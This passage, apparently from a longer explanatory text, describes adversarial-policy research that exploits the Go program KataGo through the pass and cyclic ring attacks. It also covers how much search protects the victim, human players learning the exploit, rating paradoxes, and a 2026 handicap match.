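The robots in the Berkeley experiments were competent but not exceptional, and their networks chose each movement without looking ahead. KataGo plays better than any human and searches before it moves. Wang and colleagues chose it because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit, so a successful attack would suggest that many other systems are vulnerable. They also thought Go favoured the victim, because a Go program always faces an opponent who is trying to win, so its average results should be a fair guide to its worst ones.

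KataGo was also a practical target. Anyone can run a copy, and the project publishes networks from every stage of training, which gave the team a ready supply of weaker opponents. Its creator, David Wu, had already dealt with several known weaknesses of Go programs by hand. For example, programs often misjudge ladders, long chases across the board in which each side has only one sensible move at a time, so KataGo's network receives the result of a separate ladder calculation as part of its input. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo for practice and analysis since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weaknesses they found.

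The idea for the project came from a board position that Michael Dennis, a team member, had devised to confuse KataGo. In one such hand-built position, Black can always win by connecting a row of separate groups, as long as Black answers each white move that threatens to keep two of them apart. When KataGo plays both sides, Black loses 40% of the games. But such a position would rarely arise in real play. An adversarial policy has a harder task because it must start from an empty board and reach a position that KataGo misplays, while KataGo chooses its own moves.

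The main victim was the strongest KataGo network that had a reliable rating at the time. Without search, it plays about as well as a weak professional or a top-100 European player. Wang and colleagues estimate that it would rank among the world's top 500 players with eight visits per move and that it becomes superhuman at around 128. At 512 visits, its estimated rating is more than 600 points above the best human's, so it would be expected to win about 97% of games against that player. These estimates link matches between different programs and assume that the results are transitive. That assumption is reasonable for programs built to play Go well, but it fails badly for the adversary.

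### Training an opponent for KataGo

As in the robot experiments, Wang and colleagues froze the victim and trained an adversary against it. They replaced the PPO algorithm with the AlphaZero-style training that had produced KataGo, so the adversary also has a policy head and a value head and searches before each move. In this procedure, which they call victim-play, the adversary plays against the frozen victim instead of itself and learns only from its own turns. If it also learned from the victim's turns, it would begin to imitate KataGo instead of learning to beat it.

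The adversary's network has six blocks of layers, compared with 40 in the main victim's, and uses about a fiftieth as much computation to evaluate a position.

The tree search needed a larger change. Ordinary search assumes that the opponent will look for the moves that are worst for the searching player. This makes sense in self-play, where both players are the same program, but it hides exactly what an attacker is looking for. Suppose a trap wins the game if the victim gives the wrong reply, and leaves the adversary with only a 10% chance if the victim gives the right one. Ordinary search gradually concentrates on the right reply and values the trap at about 0.1. If the victim actually gives the wrong reply nine times out of ten, the trap is worth

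$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.91.$$

Adversarial Monte Carlo tree search, or A-MCTS, corrects this by asking the victim's network for the victim's replies. This is why the attack needs gray-box access. At the adversary's turns, the walk down the tree follows the usual formula. At the victim's turns, the formula no longer applies. In the sampling variant, A-MCTS-S, the search draws the next position $c$ at random from the probabilities that the victim's policy head gives at position $x$:

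$$c \sim \pi_\nu(\cdot \mid x).$$

The search also changes how it counts. Each position in the tree gets a weight

$$w(x)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if the victim is to move and the game is not over,}\\ 1 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

and the averages and visit counts in the formula use these weights. The adversary's value estimates therefore come only from finished games and from positions where it is the adversary's turn, which are also the positions its network trains on.

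A-MCTS-S almost perfectly predicts the moves of a victim that does not use search. The small remaining error arises because KataGo averages its policy over rotated and reflected copies of the board before it moves. A variant called A-MCTS-S++ reproduces this averaging, but simulating the victim then takes up to eight times as much computation.

A victim that searches is harder to predict, because its search may choose a different move from the one its policy head ranks highest. The recursive variant, A-MCTS-R, simulates the victim's full search at every point in the tree where the victim is to move. This models the victim as accurately as possible if the simulation uses the real victim's settings, but it multiplies the adversary's computation by the number of visits the victim uses. An adversary with 600 visits that simulates a victim with 4,096 needs roughly 2.5 million evaluations for one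 move. Wang and colleagues therefore trained their main adversaries with the sampling variant, even against victims that searched.

The adversary's network starts with random weights. Gray-box access rules out copying KataGo's weights, and the team also thought that an adversary that began as a good Go player might become a better one instead of finding a weakness. In the robot experiments, an adversary that started from a normal opponent had failed to improve.

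An adversary that starts as a random network loses practically every game against a strong one, so it learns almost nothing from the results about which moves were better. KataGo's design helps because, besides choosing moves and predicting the winner, its network learns to predict extra facts about the game, such as the opponent's next move and which player will end up owning each point. These predictions aren't used to choose moves, but they give the adversary something to learn from even when it loses, because every lost game still ends with hundreds of points owned by one side or the other.

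The team also used a curriculum, a series of increasingly difficult opponents. The adversary starts against an early KataGo network and moves on to a later one when its win rate passes a threshold. Once it can beat the strongest network playing without search, the team can raise the difficulty further by giving that network more visits. The first attack's curriculum had six networks, all without search, and a threshold of 50%. The second attack's had 28 stages, starting with a much weaker network and ending with the strongest one at 131,072 visits. Its threshold rose to 75% when the victim began to search.

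### The pass attack

The first adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo's strongest network playing without search. The adversary itself searched with 600 visits per move. Training it took 20.4 GPU-days, where one GPU-day is a V100 graphics processor running for a day. Training KataGo took at least 15,881 GPU-days, so the adversary used at most about 0.13% as much compute.

The adversary secures one corner and lets KataGo spread over the rest of the board. It places a few stones inside KataGo's area and then passes. KataGo's network predicts an overwhelming win, so KataGo passes too. This ends the game, and the adversary wins when the points are counted.

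*Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) goes through the scoring of a game in which the adversary plays Black. The first step removes stones certain to be dead. Black's stray stones inside White's area remain, because they could still live if White never responded. Next, a player gets an empty region only if it borders no opposing stones. The empty points in Black's corner border only black stones, so Black gets them. White's much larger region borders both White's stones and Black's stray ones, so neither player gets it. White is left with little more than the points its own stones occupy, and Black wins by a wide margin.

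KataGo could have avoided this by playing on and capturing the stray stones. In a sample of 250 games, it passed and lost 247 times, and it won the three games in which it didn't pass. After its final move, its value head always put its chance of winning above 99.5%. On average, it predicted a win by about 135 points when it was one pass away from losing by about 86.

The adversary's network, in contrast, predicted that it would win 98.6% of its games, and it won 98.8%. A much smaller network could therefore learn to evaluate these positions. Wang and colleagues conjecture that KataGo evaluated them badly because they were so unlike anything in its self-play games.

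Much simpler opponents sometimes won too. The team wrote four simple programs, including one that plays random moves as close to the edge as it can. Playing as White, this program won 45% of its games against the strongest network playing without search, though mostly because of the 6.5-point bonus for moving second. An older KataGo network, from about a quarter of the way through training, lost every game to this program and to one that chose moves uniformly at random. The robot runner, by contrast, was almost never stopped by a limp or randomly moving opponent. Part of KataGo's problem with passing was therefore very easy to find, but only the trained adversary could exploit the strongest network consistently and with either colour.

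Search protected the victim well. Against eight visits, the adversary's win rate dropped to 15% with the sampling variant. The recursive variant, which could foresee the effects of the victim's search, won 88% of games at eight visits but only 8% at 16, and the attack failed at 32 or more. These results are weaker than those the team first reported. The 2022 workshop paper *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, by Wang, Gleave and colleagues, had put the win rate at over 50% against a KataGo with enough search to be "near-superhuman". The team later re-evaluated this adversary with settings closer to those of normal matches.

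### Was it only a scoring trick?

Human players would have agreed that the stray stones were dead and awarded these games to KataGo. In an online discussion titled *adversarial policies beat professional level go ais*, one commenter objected that computer Go has technical rules that humans don't use and that the attack "relies on abusing those technicalities". The commenter thought KataGo had probably learned to play by human rules and passed because, by those rules, it had already won. The commenter later edited the comment to say that the situation was less clear-cut than it had first appeared.

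KataGo's training counts against this explanation. KataGo trained under many combinations of rules, and its network receives the current rules as input, so it can adapt its play to them. No combination was more common in training than the one used in the experiments, which Wang and colleagues had told KataGo to follow. KataGo does have optional features that make it pass and score more like a human, but the team had switched them off.

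These rules were still a small part of the network's training. Wu estimated their share at "a few %", or perhaps 10% to 20% counting rule sets whose differences shouldn't matter here. This might help explain why the network's evaluations of the endings were so poor, but the games still count as losses.

Gleave and colleagues reply that the attack is interesting for machine learning regardless of human custom. How people settle a game isn't built into KataGo, so its safety under human rules is largely luck. They also suggest that the problem lasted for years because it didn't affect games against people, where someone might have found it and fixed it much earlier.

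The objection limits what the pass attack can show about KataGo's skill at Go. In these games, KataGo had built a much better position on the board. Its mistake was to stop playing, which a short piece of code can prevent.

Wang and colleagues wrote this code. The patched program cannot pass while it has a legal move outside territory that is already permanently safe for it. It also cannot play inside that territory, because a program unable to pass might otherwise fill in its own eyes and lose the stones. The first adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched version. The patch weakened KataGo only slightly, and the patched version won 46% of its games against the original, both without search and at 2,048 visits.

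But the patch created a new weakness. In some positions, which players call seki, two opposing groups share their last liberties, and whoever plays there first loses stones. The right move is to pass, but the patched program often isn't allowed to, so it plays into the shared space and loses its group. In one example, the original KataGo passes and wins by 8.5 points, while the patched version loses by 25.5. Wang and colleagues discovered this when they trained another adversary, starting from the weights of an early KataGo network. The adversary consistently set up such positions and beat the patched program, but lost to the original.

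### The cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues repeated the method against the patched KataGo, this time with a randomly initialized adversary, which learned a completely different strategy. In this strategy, which they call the cyclic attack, the adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it.

A strong player on the team analysed a typical game. KataGo played Black, with the patch and 1,600 visits per move, and the adversary played White.

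White makes poor moves from the start. Before move 10, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at over 90%, and a strong human in its position would also have a large advantage. At move 20, White begins to build a small square group in one quarter of the board, which is dead by normal standards. Elsewhere, White plays mostly on the second and third lines from the edge and leaves the centre to KataGo. The team suspects that this helps White later, because KataGo becomes so strong in the centre that it can leave many of White's moves there unanswered.

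At move 74, White begins to use the apparently dead stones. Over more than 100 moves, Black's stones form a closed loop around them, while White builds a wall around the loop, cutting it off from Black's other stones. The loop is now trapped between the white stones inside it and the wall outside.

Until White plays move 189, Black can still save the ring with a simple move and win by a huge margin. The analysis suggests that even someone who had been playing for only a few months might find that move. KataGo, playing Black, doesn't, and move 189 makes escape impossible. The game continues for another 109 moves, but losing such a large group has already decided it.

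The objection about scoring doesn't apply here, because the adversary captures KataGo's stones rather than relying on an unusual way of counting stones that both players would regard as dead. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, games against the patched program usually continue until every point on the board is permanently settled. In the site's sample games against the patched program without search, the adversary wins by between 106.5 and 137.5 points.

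The attack doesn't depend on the patch. The adversary won all 1,000 games against the original KataGo without search, and all 1,048 against the patched version. Wang and colleagues confirmed that it never won by tricking the victim into passing. The attack does need room for the ring. Against KataGo with 8,192 visits, the adversary formed rings and won games only on boards of at least 12×12.

Training this adversary took about 2,223 GPU-days, or 14% of KataGo's training compute, much more than the pass attack needed. The adversary played only about a million games, less than 2% of the 57 million that KataGo played in training, but many were against victims that searched heavily, and those games take a lot of compute to generate. An earlier version trained with 4.7% of KataGo's compute won 65% of its games against the patched program at 4,096 visits, and one trained with 7.6% won 94%. Nearly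 doubling the compute after that raised the win rate only to 95.7%.

The adversary didn't discover the ring immediately. The team's Go expert looked at sample games from different points in the adversary's 545 million steps of training. Early on, it won mainly against weak networks, by capturing groups whose liberties they had misjudged, and the expert could see no consistent plan. At around 220 million steps, it was regularly beating the strongest network without search. It enticed the victim into building a huge group with few liberties and surrounded it with single stones that the victim could capture at any time. Often the victim's decisive mistake was to fill one of the group's last two liberties to keep its stones connected. The adversary then took the last liberty and captured the group.

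Some of these huge groups were rings, but most were not. The ring became the main method only at about 270 million steps, and the adversary did not consistently beat a victim that used search until nearly 500 million.

As the adversary learned to beat the best network, it became worse at beating the weakest one in the curriculum. The expert thinks this is because the weak network, like a human beginner, plays many unnecessary defensive moves when it is far ahead, and some of them happen to save the large group, though the network didn't seem to recognize the trap. A stronger player uses those turns on more valuable parts of the board, which is normally correct but loses against this adversary.

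### How much does search protect the victim?

Gleave had told Filan that tree search would make a program like AlphaGo much harder to attack. The pass attack supported him, as it stopped working after a small amount of search. The cyclic attack continued to work at levels far beyond normal play. The table gives the adversary's results against the original KataGo, with the adversary itself using 600 visits:

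| Victim's visits per move | Adversary wins | Games |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 82% | 50 |
| 10,000,000 | 72% | 50 |

At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. The adversary's 97.3% win rate against it means its exploitability is at least 0.47 out of a possible 0.5, so by this measure it is almost as exploitable as a program that resigns every game.

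The last two rows are less precise. With 50 games, the true win rate against ten million visits could plausibly be from about 58% to 84%, which overlaps with the plausible range for one million. The ten-million-visit victim was also somewhat weaker than its visit count suggests, because it ran 1,024 lines of search in parallel to finish the games in a reasonable time, and this makes each visit slightly less useful. The table therefore supports a decline from 97% over the whole range, but not an exact figure for each step.

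More search makes KataGo harder to beat, but ten million visits take over an hour per move, which is too slow to rely on. Even with that much search, KataGo lost most of its games to the adversary. ELF OpenGo used about a hundredth as much search when it won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals.

More search improved KataGo's judgment in a test on positions from games it had lost. Win rates alone couldn't establish this, because a victim that searches more might win more often by forming fewer rings or becoming harder for the adversary to predict. To test judgment directly, the team took ten games that KataGo had lost at 1,600 visits to an earlier version of the adversary. For each game, their Go expert found the last position in which KataGo could still have won. The team then gave KataGo more search in that position and checked whether it ranked a winning move first. It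 did so in two of the ten positions at 5,000 visits, five at 50,000 and eight at 500,000.

But an adversary that trains against deeper search can learn to set deeper traps. The team compared 25 wins by the earlier adversary with 25 by the final one against a victim with ten million visits. They counted the moves from KataGo's last chance to win until the ring's capture. The average was 6.4 for the earlier adversary and 8.4 for the final one, a difference that chance would produce less than 2% of the time. KataGo then has to search further ahead to find the loss, through positions with more possible moves. Because the search relies on the network's evaluations, it can spend many visits on continuations in which the ring still appears safe.

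In the most extreme test, the team took five positions from games that the adversary had won against a victim with one million visits. They gave KataGo a billion visits to find a winning move in each position, and it chose a losing move every time. The adversary had won the original games by 97.5 to 189.5 points, according to the records on *Adversarial policies in Go*. Five positions chosen from lost games don't give a failure rate, but they show that a thousandfold increase in search can still be insufficient. Wang and colleagues conclude that search is useful for making a system more robust, but that more search alone is unlikely to fix this weakness without revolutionary progress in hardware.

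### Why more search doesn't help the adversary

Against the patched victim at 4,096 visits, the adversary did best with between 128 and 600 visits. More than 600 brought no improvement and may have made it worse, whereas KataGo benefits from searching more. The adversary also beat victims that examined thousands of times as many positions per move, so it wasn't winning by out-calculating them.

Wang and colleagues infer that the adversary's strategy doesn't benefit from looking further ahead. Its search method may also limit the benefit of extra visits. A-MCTS-S assumes that the victim plays directly from its policy head, so with more visits it calculates more thoroughly how to beat a KataGo that doesn't search. If the real KataGo searches and finds a better reply, the extra calculation is wasted or misleading.

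The adversary's losses support this explanation. The team's expert examined ten of them and found a ring, or a ring missing one stone, in every game. In six games, KataGo broke through the surrounding stones before the adversary had a clear chance to capture the ring. In the other four, the adversary could have captured it immediately or on its next turn with correct play, but let it escape. In some of these games, the adversary's search had predicted that KataGo wouldn't defend, so it delayed the capture. The recursive variant, which simulates KataGo's search, found the right move in such cases.

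A second check gave a similar result. The adversary lost nine of 50 games against KataGo at one million visits, and in five of those losses it had held a winning position at some point. The team returned to the last winning position in each of the five games and let the adversary simulate KataGo's search. Ten simulated visits were enough to correct its mistake in two of the positions. The third needed 100 visits, the fourth 10,000 and the fifth 100,000.

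A better model of the victim can therefore help where more calculation by the adversary does not, and the model needn't simulate the victim completely. An adversary that makes 600 visits and simulates 100 visits for each victim reply does about 60,000 extra evaluations per move, far fewer than the million its opponent makes. The same adversary could probably win more than 82% of its games against that opponent, although the team tested this only on selected positions and in a small number of games against a weaker victim.

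The adversary's losses are as lopsided as its wins. It gives up most of the board to build and surround the ring, so it has almost nothing left if the capture fails. *Adversarial policies in Go* includes a game in which KataGo, at ten million visits, beat the adversary by 282.5 points on a board with only 361.

### A parallel attack on AlphaZero

While Wang and colleagues were attacking KataGo, Timbers and colleagues independently trained a program to exploit a replica of DeepMind's AlphaZero. In Go, the program's search works much like A-MCTS-S and also takes the opponent's replies from the replica's policy head. In actual play, the replica used 800 simulations per move, roughly equivalent to 800 visits.

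Without a curriculum, the trained program won about 20% of its games against the standard AlphaZero. Timbers and colleagues then trained it against an opponent that started with one simulation and increased to 800 in six steps. They report that this raised its win rate to around 90%. Wang and colleagues interpret the published curve as showing a win rate of 90% against AlphaZero without search and 65% against AlphaZero with 800 simulations.

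The two runs show how much an estimate of exploitability depends on the attacker. The first run alone was consistent with AlphaZero being close to perfect. The curriculum changed only how the attacker was trained, yet the resulting 65% win rate implies an exploitability of at least 0.15.

This victim's strength is uncertain, because the replica is proprietary and had never played KataGo or a human. Wang and colleagues estimated its strength from its results against older programs whose level against humans was known. One comparison put it among the top 300 players in the world, and another put it near the very top. A third, through earlier versions of AlphaGo, suggested it was slightly stronger than Lee Sedol, the champion AlphaGo had beaten in 2016. The replica may have been superhuman, but KataGo at 4,096 visits certainly was, so the KataGo result is clearer evidence that exceptional strength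 doesn't prevent these failures.

The AlphaZero result shows that the problem extends beyond one program. Gleave and colleagues regard the success of two teams against two programs as strong evidence that the AlphaZero approach is inherently vulnerable. The evidence for a weakness in this general design is good, but the two attacks had much in common. For example, both used a search that queries the victim's network, and both gradually increased how much the victim searched.

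Timbers and colleagues also compared the standard AlphaZero with a version whose value head had learned by a different method. The modified version won about 77% of the games between them. But when they trained an attacker against each version without a curriculum, the attacker won about 40% of its games against the modified version, twice its win rate against the standard one. Neither figure is high enough to establish a lower bound on exploitability, and a better attack might reverse the order. Still, a developer who chose between the two by playing them against each other would have picked the version that lost more often to this attack.

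## Can people use the attack, and is KataGo still superhuman?

The cyclic adversary trained only against KataGo, and during games it uses KataGo's network to predict its opponent's replies. To test whether the attack depended on this, Wang and colleagues ran the adversary unchanged against two other AlphaZero-style programs, Leela Zero with up to 40,000 visits per move and ELF OpenGo with 80,000. At these settings, both programs won most of their games against KataGo with 128 visits, about the level at which KataGo becomes superhuman.

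The adversary won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo, capturing rings as it does against KataGo. It was still predicting KataGo's moves rather than those of its new opponents, so its predictions were often wrong. Tony Wang, one of the paper's authors, explained in the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a LessWrong post from early 2023, that modelling the new opponents properly would have taken a lot of extra programming and that he wasn't sure it would help.

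The low win rates don't show that the other programs evaluate rings any better. In the same discussion, David Wu, KataGo's creator, reported that he had entered ring positions by hand into Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, and that all three evaluated them as badly as KataGo did. He thought the win rates were low mainly because the adversary had never trained against these opponents, though differences in style might also make rings easier or harder to set up against a given program. In a later interview, Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, he said that nearly every program people had been able to test shared the weakness.

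An adversary can adapt so closely to one victim that it loses to another program with the same kind of weakness. For much of its training, the first adversary, which used the pass attack, beat both the latest KataGo network and an older, weaker one more than 90% of the time. As it continued training against the latest network, its win rate against the older one fell to about 22%.

### A person learns the attack

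Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, learned the cyclic attack from records of the adversary's games and then used it without a computer's help. According to the LessWrong post, he was about 6 dan amateur when he played actively, roughly equivalent to an international master in chess. That is unusually strong, but below professional level.

The human player follows the adversary's plan, getting the program to form a ring around a small group and then surrounding the ring. He has to make the ring's capture certain before the program responds to the threat, while holding enough of the rest of the board for the capture to win the game. According to the LessWrong post, his outer wall can be quite loose as long as the ring can't break out, and the program often helps by playing small, non-urgent moves elsewhere.

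Pelrine beat KataGo and Leela Zero with 100,000 visits each, a setting at which even top professionals normally can't beat either program. In the KataGo game, he had the inner group in place by move 36. By move 95, he had created a position in which KataGo's best move was to complete the ring, so doing so wasn't itself a mistake. He had surrounded the ring by move 122, and KataGo resigned at move 210.

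Pelrine also won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo that someone outside the team ran on the KGS Go server, where it was the strongest program available at the time. He then won games in which he gave it three, five and nine handicap stones, which are extra stones that the weaker player puts on the board before the game starts. Wang and colleagues estimate that a human professional with nine extra stones would win virtually every game against any opponent. In the nine-stone game, Pelrine's outer wall still had many defects at move 141, and the program could easily have saved its ring by making eyes or capturing key stones. It did neither, and resigned at move 227.

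Other people have since used the attack against KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, Sai and the Chinese program FineArt. Tony Wang pointed to a player on the video site Bilibili who appeared to have beaten several versions of KataGo after giving them nine handicap stones.

These wins make it unlikely that the adversary depends on an intricate pattern of stones that only a neural network could find. People can learn its plan and adapt it to new positions and opponents. They also don't need access to the victim's network or many practice games against it. Wang and colleagues point out that an attacker could therefore develop an attack on an open-source program and use it against a closed one. Carrying out the plan still takes skill, and the LessWrong post warns readers that they probably couldn't do it themselves.

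Beating the adversary takes far less skill than beating KataGo. The team put it on KGS for a month under the name Adversary_0, and the public games confirmed that novices could beat it. Tony Wang, who calls himself a weak amateur, has beaten it too.

### What rating would the adversary have?

Go players, like chess players, often compare their strength using Elo ratings. If players A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the formula predicts that A will beat B with probability

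$$P = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}.$$

Solving for the difference gives

$$R_A-R_B = 400\,\log_{10}\frac{P}{1-P}.$$

The adversary wins about 97% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. Its lead should therefore be $400\log_{10}(0.97/0.03)$, or about 600 points.

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo has a rating of about 4,500 at 512 visits, and it is stronger still at 4,096. On the same scale, the world's top player had 3,845 at the time, and a weak professional has about 2,740. The adversary's other results imply very different ratings:

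| Result | Implied rating of the adversary |
|---|---|
| Wins 97% against KataGo at 4,096 visits, rated above 4,500 | Above 5,100 |
| Wins 3.5% against ELF OpenGo at 80,000 visits, rated about 4,400 | About 3,800 |
| Loses to amateurs, rated below a weak professional | Below 2,740 |

If the first row gave the adversary's true strength, a weak professional would beat it about once in 800,000 games, and an amateur even less often. The second row would make it about as good as the best human. Tony Wang made a similar calculation to explain why a 3.5% win rate is impressive. He found that someone who won that share of games against the world's top player would have a rating of about 3,245, which would put them among the top 250 players.

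More games wouldn't remove the contradiction, because the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats the amateurs, and the amateurs beat the adversary. In Balduzzi and colleagues' terms, a rating can describe only the transitive part of a game, and the adversary's results are mostly cyclic.

The adversary's rating would depend on its opponents. It would appear to be the strongest player in the world if it played only KataGo, and a beginner if it played only amateurs. If it played both, its rating would fall somewhere in between and wouldn't accurately predict its results against either. Ratings work well for most players because the skills that help them beat one opponent also help against others. KataGo's own rating has a related limitation, since it comes almost entirely from games against opponents who weren't using the attack.

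### The dispute over "superhuman"

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* argues that "superhuman" no longer fits, because strong human players can beat the strongest programs. An earlier version described Go as "solved" and then "unsolved". Several readers objected that a solved game is one whose result under perfect play is known, which has never been true of Go on a full-size board. The writer didn't think the wording was confusing in practice, but changed the title because readers clearly disagreed.

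A more substantial objection was that people hadn't really beaten KataGo by themselves, because they used a strategy that a computer had found with up to 14% as much compute as KataGo's own training. One reader imagined querying a perfect simulation of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen millions of times to find a way to beat him. The reader thought it would be borderline whether someone who won with that plan had beaten Carlsen.

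The writer replied that chess players already prepare with computers, and nobody credits the computer with the win. A person also can't memorize replies to every possible position, so the computer has to supply a general idea and the player has to apply it during the game. Much of learning Go works this way. This is a good defence of counting Pelrine's wins as human wins, because he had no help during the games and no script that contained his opponents' moves.

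The writer also doubted that Carlsen has any weakness a generally weak player could exploit in this way. Another reader suggested that Carlsen would probably have an answer even if someone refuted one of his openings. Unlike a human champion, who can change plans after a loss, a released network stays the same until someone retrains it. Wang and colleagues cite this difference as a reason to be cautious about ratings on public servers, where people can play the same program repeatedly and adjust to it.

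A reader also objected that the problem might be specific to KataGo, but withdrew the objection after Tony Wang described the results against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo.

Much of the remaining disagreement comes from using one word for two properties. Average strength is how well a program does against some range of opponents. Using $u(\pi',\pi)$ for what an opponent $\pi'$ takes from the program $\pi$, as before, it depends on

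$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi'\sim D}\,[u(\pi',\pi)],$$

where $D$ is the mix of opponents it normally meets. Worst-case strength, which exploitability measures, depends only on the single best opponent. Suppose that one opponent in a thousand uses the cyclic attack and wins 97% of the time. KataGo's overall win rate falls by at most about a tenth of a percentage point, but its worst-case result is still close to losing every game.

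Wang and colleagues still call KataGo superhuman and treat worst-case performance as a separate question. A commenter on the LessWrong post similarly called KataGo "strongly superhuman unless exploited by someone who knows its weakness". That is a fair description of the version Pelrine played. It was far stronger than any human in ordinary games, but the post is right that humans could still beat it. Wu has since added ring positions to KataGo's training. He says it now judges the vast majority of them correctly, though he doesn't consider the problem solved.

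### Shin Jin-seo's match against KataGo

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one in a match in Seoul. Pelrine had beaten KataGo years earlier, although PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* described Shin as the first human to do so. In the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo, *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026) made the narrower claim that Shin was the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game.

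Shin had a two-stone handicap in every game. He placed two black stones before KataGo's first move, and KataGo received only half a point in compensation. He started the final game with an 18.5-point lead and an estimated 99% chance of winning, according to 信報's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026), a Hong Kong Economic Journal report that draws on the Korean news agency Yonhap. The 99% estimate assumes both sides play at KataGo's level, so it overstates a human's chances.

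Shin also had much more time. According to the same report, he had five hours per game, followed by a single 30-second overtime period, while KataGo had no overall limit but had to play each move within 20 seconds. *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), in the Guangzhou newspaper Yangcheng Evening News (羊城晚报), reports that KataGo also had to stop calculating while Shin was thinking.

In *go lives*, Lantz interviewed the American Go teacher Nate Morse about the match in August 2026. In the first game, KataGo made a very unusual third move. Morse said Shin took this as a sign that KataGo would choose moves to exploit him instead of the best moves, and he became too cautious. He later felt forced to attack, started a fight in the centre and lost.

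In the second game, Shin chose an opening known as Mi Yuting's Flying Dagger, a long and complicated sequence that fills much of one corner. Filling the board early leaves a stronger opponent fewer chances to catch up. Morse thinks KataGo predicted that the corner would be difficult for its opponent, but Shin had memorized the right replies by studying with KataGo. KataGo recovered later in the game, and Shin said afterwards that at one point he thought he was losing, but he won by 4.5 points.

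He won the third game by 11.5 points, mostly by securing territory and avoiding complicated fights. KataGo recovered only seven points of his initial lead, and moving first is worth about seven points in an even game. Morse said the result seemed to suggest that Shin could have kept the game close with only the advantage of moving first, but he added that he didn't really believe this.

Neither Morse's account nor the news reports describe a win by the cyclic attack or any other exploit that still worked against KataGo. The closest thing to one is the Flying Dagger, which Tony Wang listed among the known weaknesses of Go programs in the 2023 discussion. He added that developers had since introduced countermeasures, so nobody could use it to beat top programs like KataGo consistently. Shin used it to simplify the game, and he had memorized moves that KataGo rated as good. Like Pelrine, he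 had prepared for a particular opponent, but his strategy didn't depend on KataGo missing something a beginner could see.

The match is therefore evidence about average strength. It suggests that the gap between the best human and KataGo under these conditions may be no more than about two stones, which is smaller than earlier results indicated. Morse said that FineArt wins about 90% of its casual online games against professionals who receive the same handicap, or slightly less against the very best. A player with a 10% chance in each game would win at least two out of three only about 3% of the time. But those online games allow one minute per move, whereas Shin had hours to think. Morse also believes that the organizers had turned down the settings that make KataGo play more aggressively in handicap games. With only three games, luck could also explain some of the result.

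Shin started with a large lead, so the match did not test KataGo's superiority in even games. Go Magic's course on the match, *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026), explains that humans can no longer compete with top programs on equal terms, and that the handicap and extra time were meant to give both sides a roughly equal chance.

We also can't learn from the match whether the cyclic attack still works, because Shin didn't try it. Pelrine, a much weaker player than Shin, beat a version of KataGo after giving it nine stones. Shin lost a game to a later version even though it gave him two stones. Morse has heard that the sponsors hope to hold a match every year. For the next one, they may let KataGo think during its opponent's turns and switch on its handicap settings.

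## Why does KataGo misjudge groups that form a ring?

When KataGo loses to the cyclic attack, it usually estimates its chance of winning at over 99% until very late in the game. The estimate then collapses, often just one move before the adversary captures the ring, when it is too late to save the stones. The same thing happened in one of the even games that a human player, Kellin Pelrine, played against JBXKata005. After move 189, the ring still had several liberties but could no longer escape. The program played on and resigned only at move 237, after Pelrine had captured the ring.

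KataGo's confidence is reasonable for most of the game, because it has a winning position until it misses its last chance to save the ring. Its clearest misjudgment comes after that, when it still predicts a win even though the position is lost.

Wang and colleagues tracked KataGo's predictions with binary cross-entropy, a standard measure of error. If KataGo gives probability $q$ to the result that actually occurs, its error is

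$$-\ln q.$$

A prediction of 50% has an error of 0.69, while a prediction made with 99% confidence has an error of 0.01 if it is right and 4.6 if it is wrong. In games that the adversary won, KataGo's error at 4,096 visits stayed well above its self-play level for most of the game and came close to that level only about 40 to 50 moves before the end. These predictions reflect search as well as the network's initial evaluation.

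In some games, KataGo's estimate swings between near-certain victory and near-certain defeat before it settles. One randomly chosen game had several such swings between moves 248 and 272, during a ko. A ko is a position in which the players could take turns capturing a single stone forever, so the rules forbid an immediate recapture and a player has to move elsewhere first. A lot can depend on a ko, so some movement is natural, but the adversary's estimates for the same game changed much more slowly and were less confident.

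### Evidence that the ring matters

These games contain many features that might cause a Go program to err, including huge groups, kos, races to capture and a small enclosed group that seems dead. To find out which matters, David Wu edited positions that KataGo's network misjudged. When he broke the ring but left the enclosed group surrounded, the misjudgment disappeared. This held whether most of the ring's liberties were outside it or shared with the group inside.

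A ring can have a break without having an opening because stones connect only along the lines of the board. Suppose four stones form a two-by-two square, with black stones on one diagonal and white stones on the other. Neither pair is connected, so Black's ring has a break there, but White's stones inside it are still not connected to the outside.

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* doubts that rings could be the full explanation, because KataGo correctly solves simpler problems in which a group has liberties inside it. Wu replied that this supports his view, since KataGo fails consistently only with a large loop. His edits also count against a reader's suggestion that KataGo misjudges the small group inside the ring, because that group was still there when the evaluation became correct. Wu described these tests in a comment without giving figures.

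In a more controlled test, Wang and colleagues made pairs of positions that differed by one or two stones, so that one position had a complete ring and the other didn't. The extra stones changed the score by at most one point and didn't affect the best next moves or which groups could live. Yet many versions of KataGo's network evaluated the two positions very differently, which is strong evidence that the network responds to the ring itself.

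In some of the adversary's games, KataGo misjudged even a ring with one stone missing. The network may treat a gap that Black can easily fill as if Black had already filled it.

### Where the difference appears in the network

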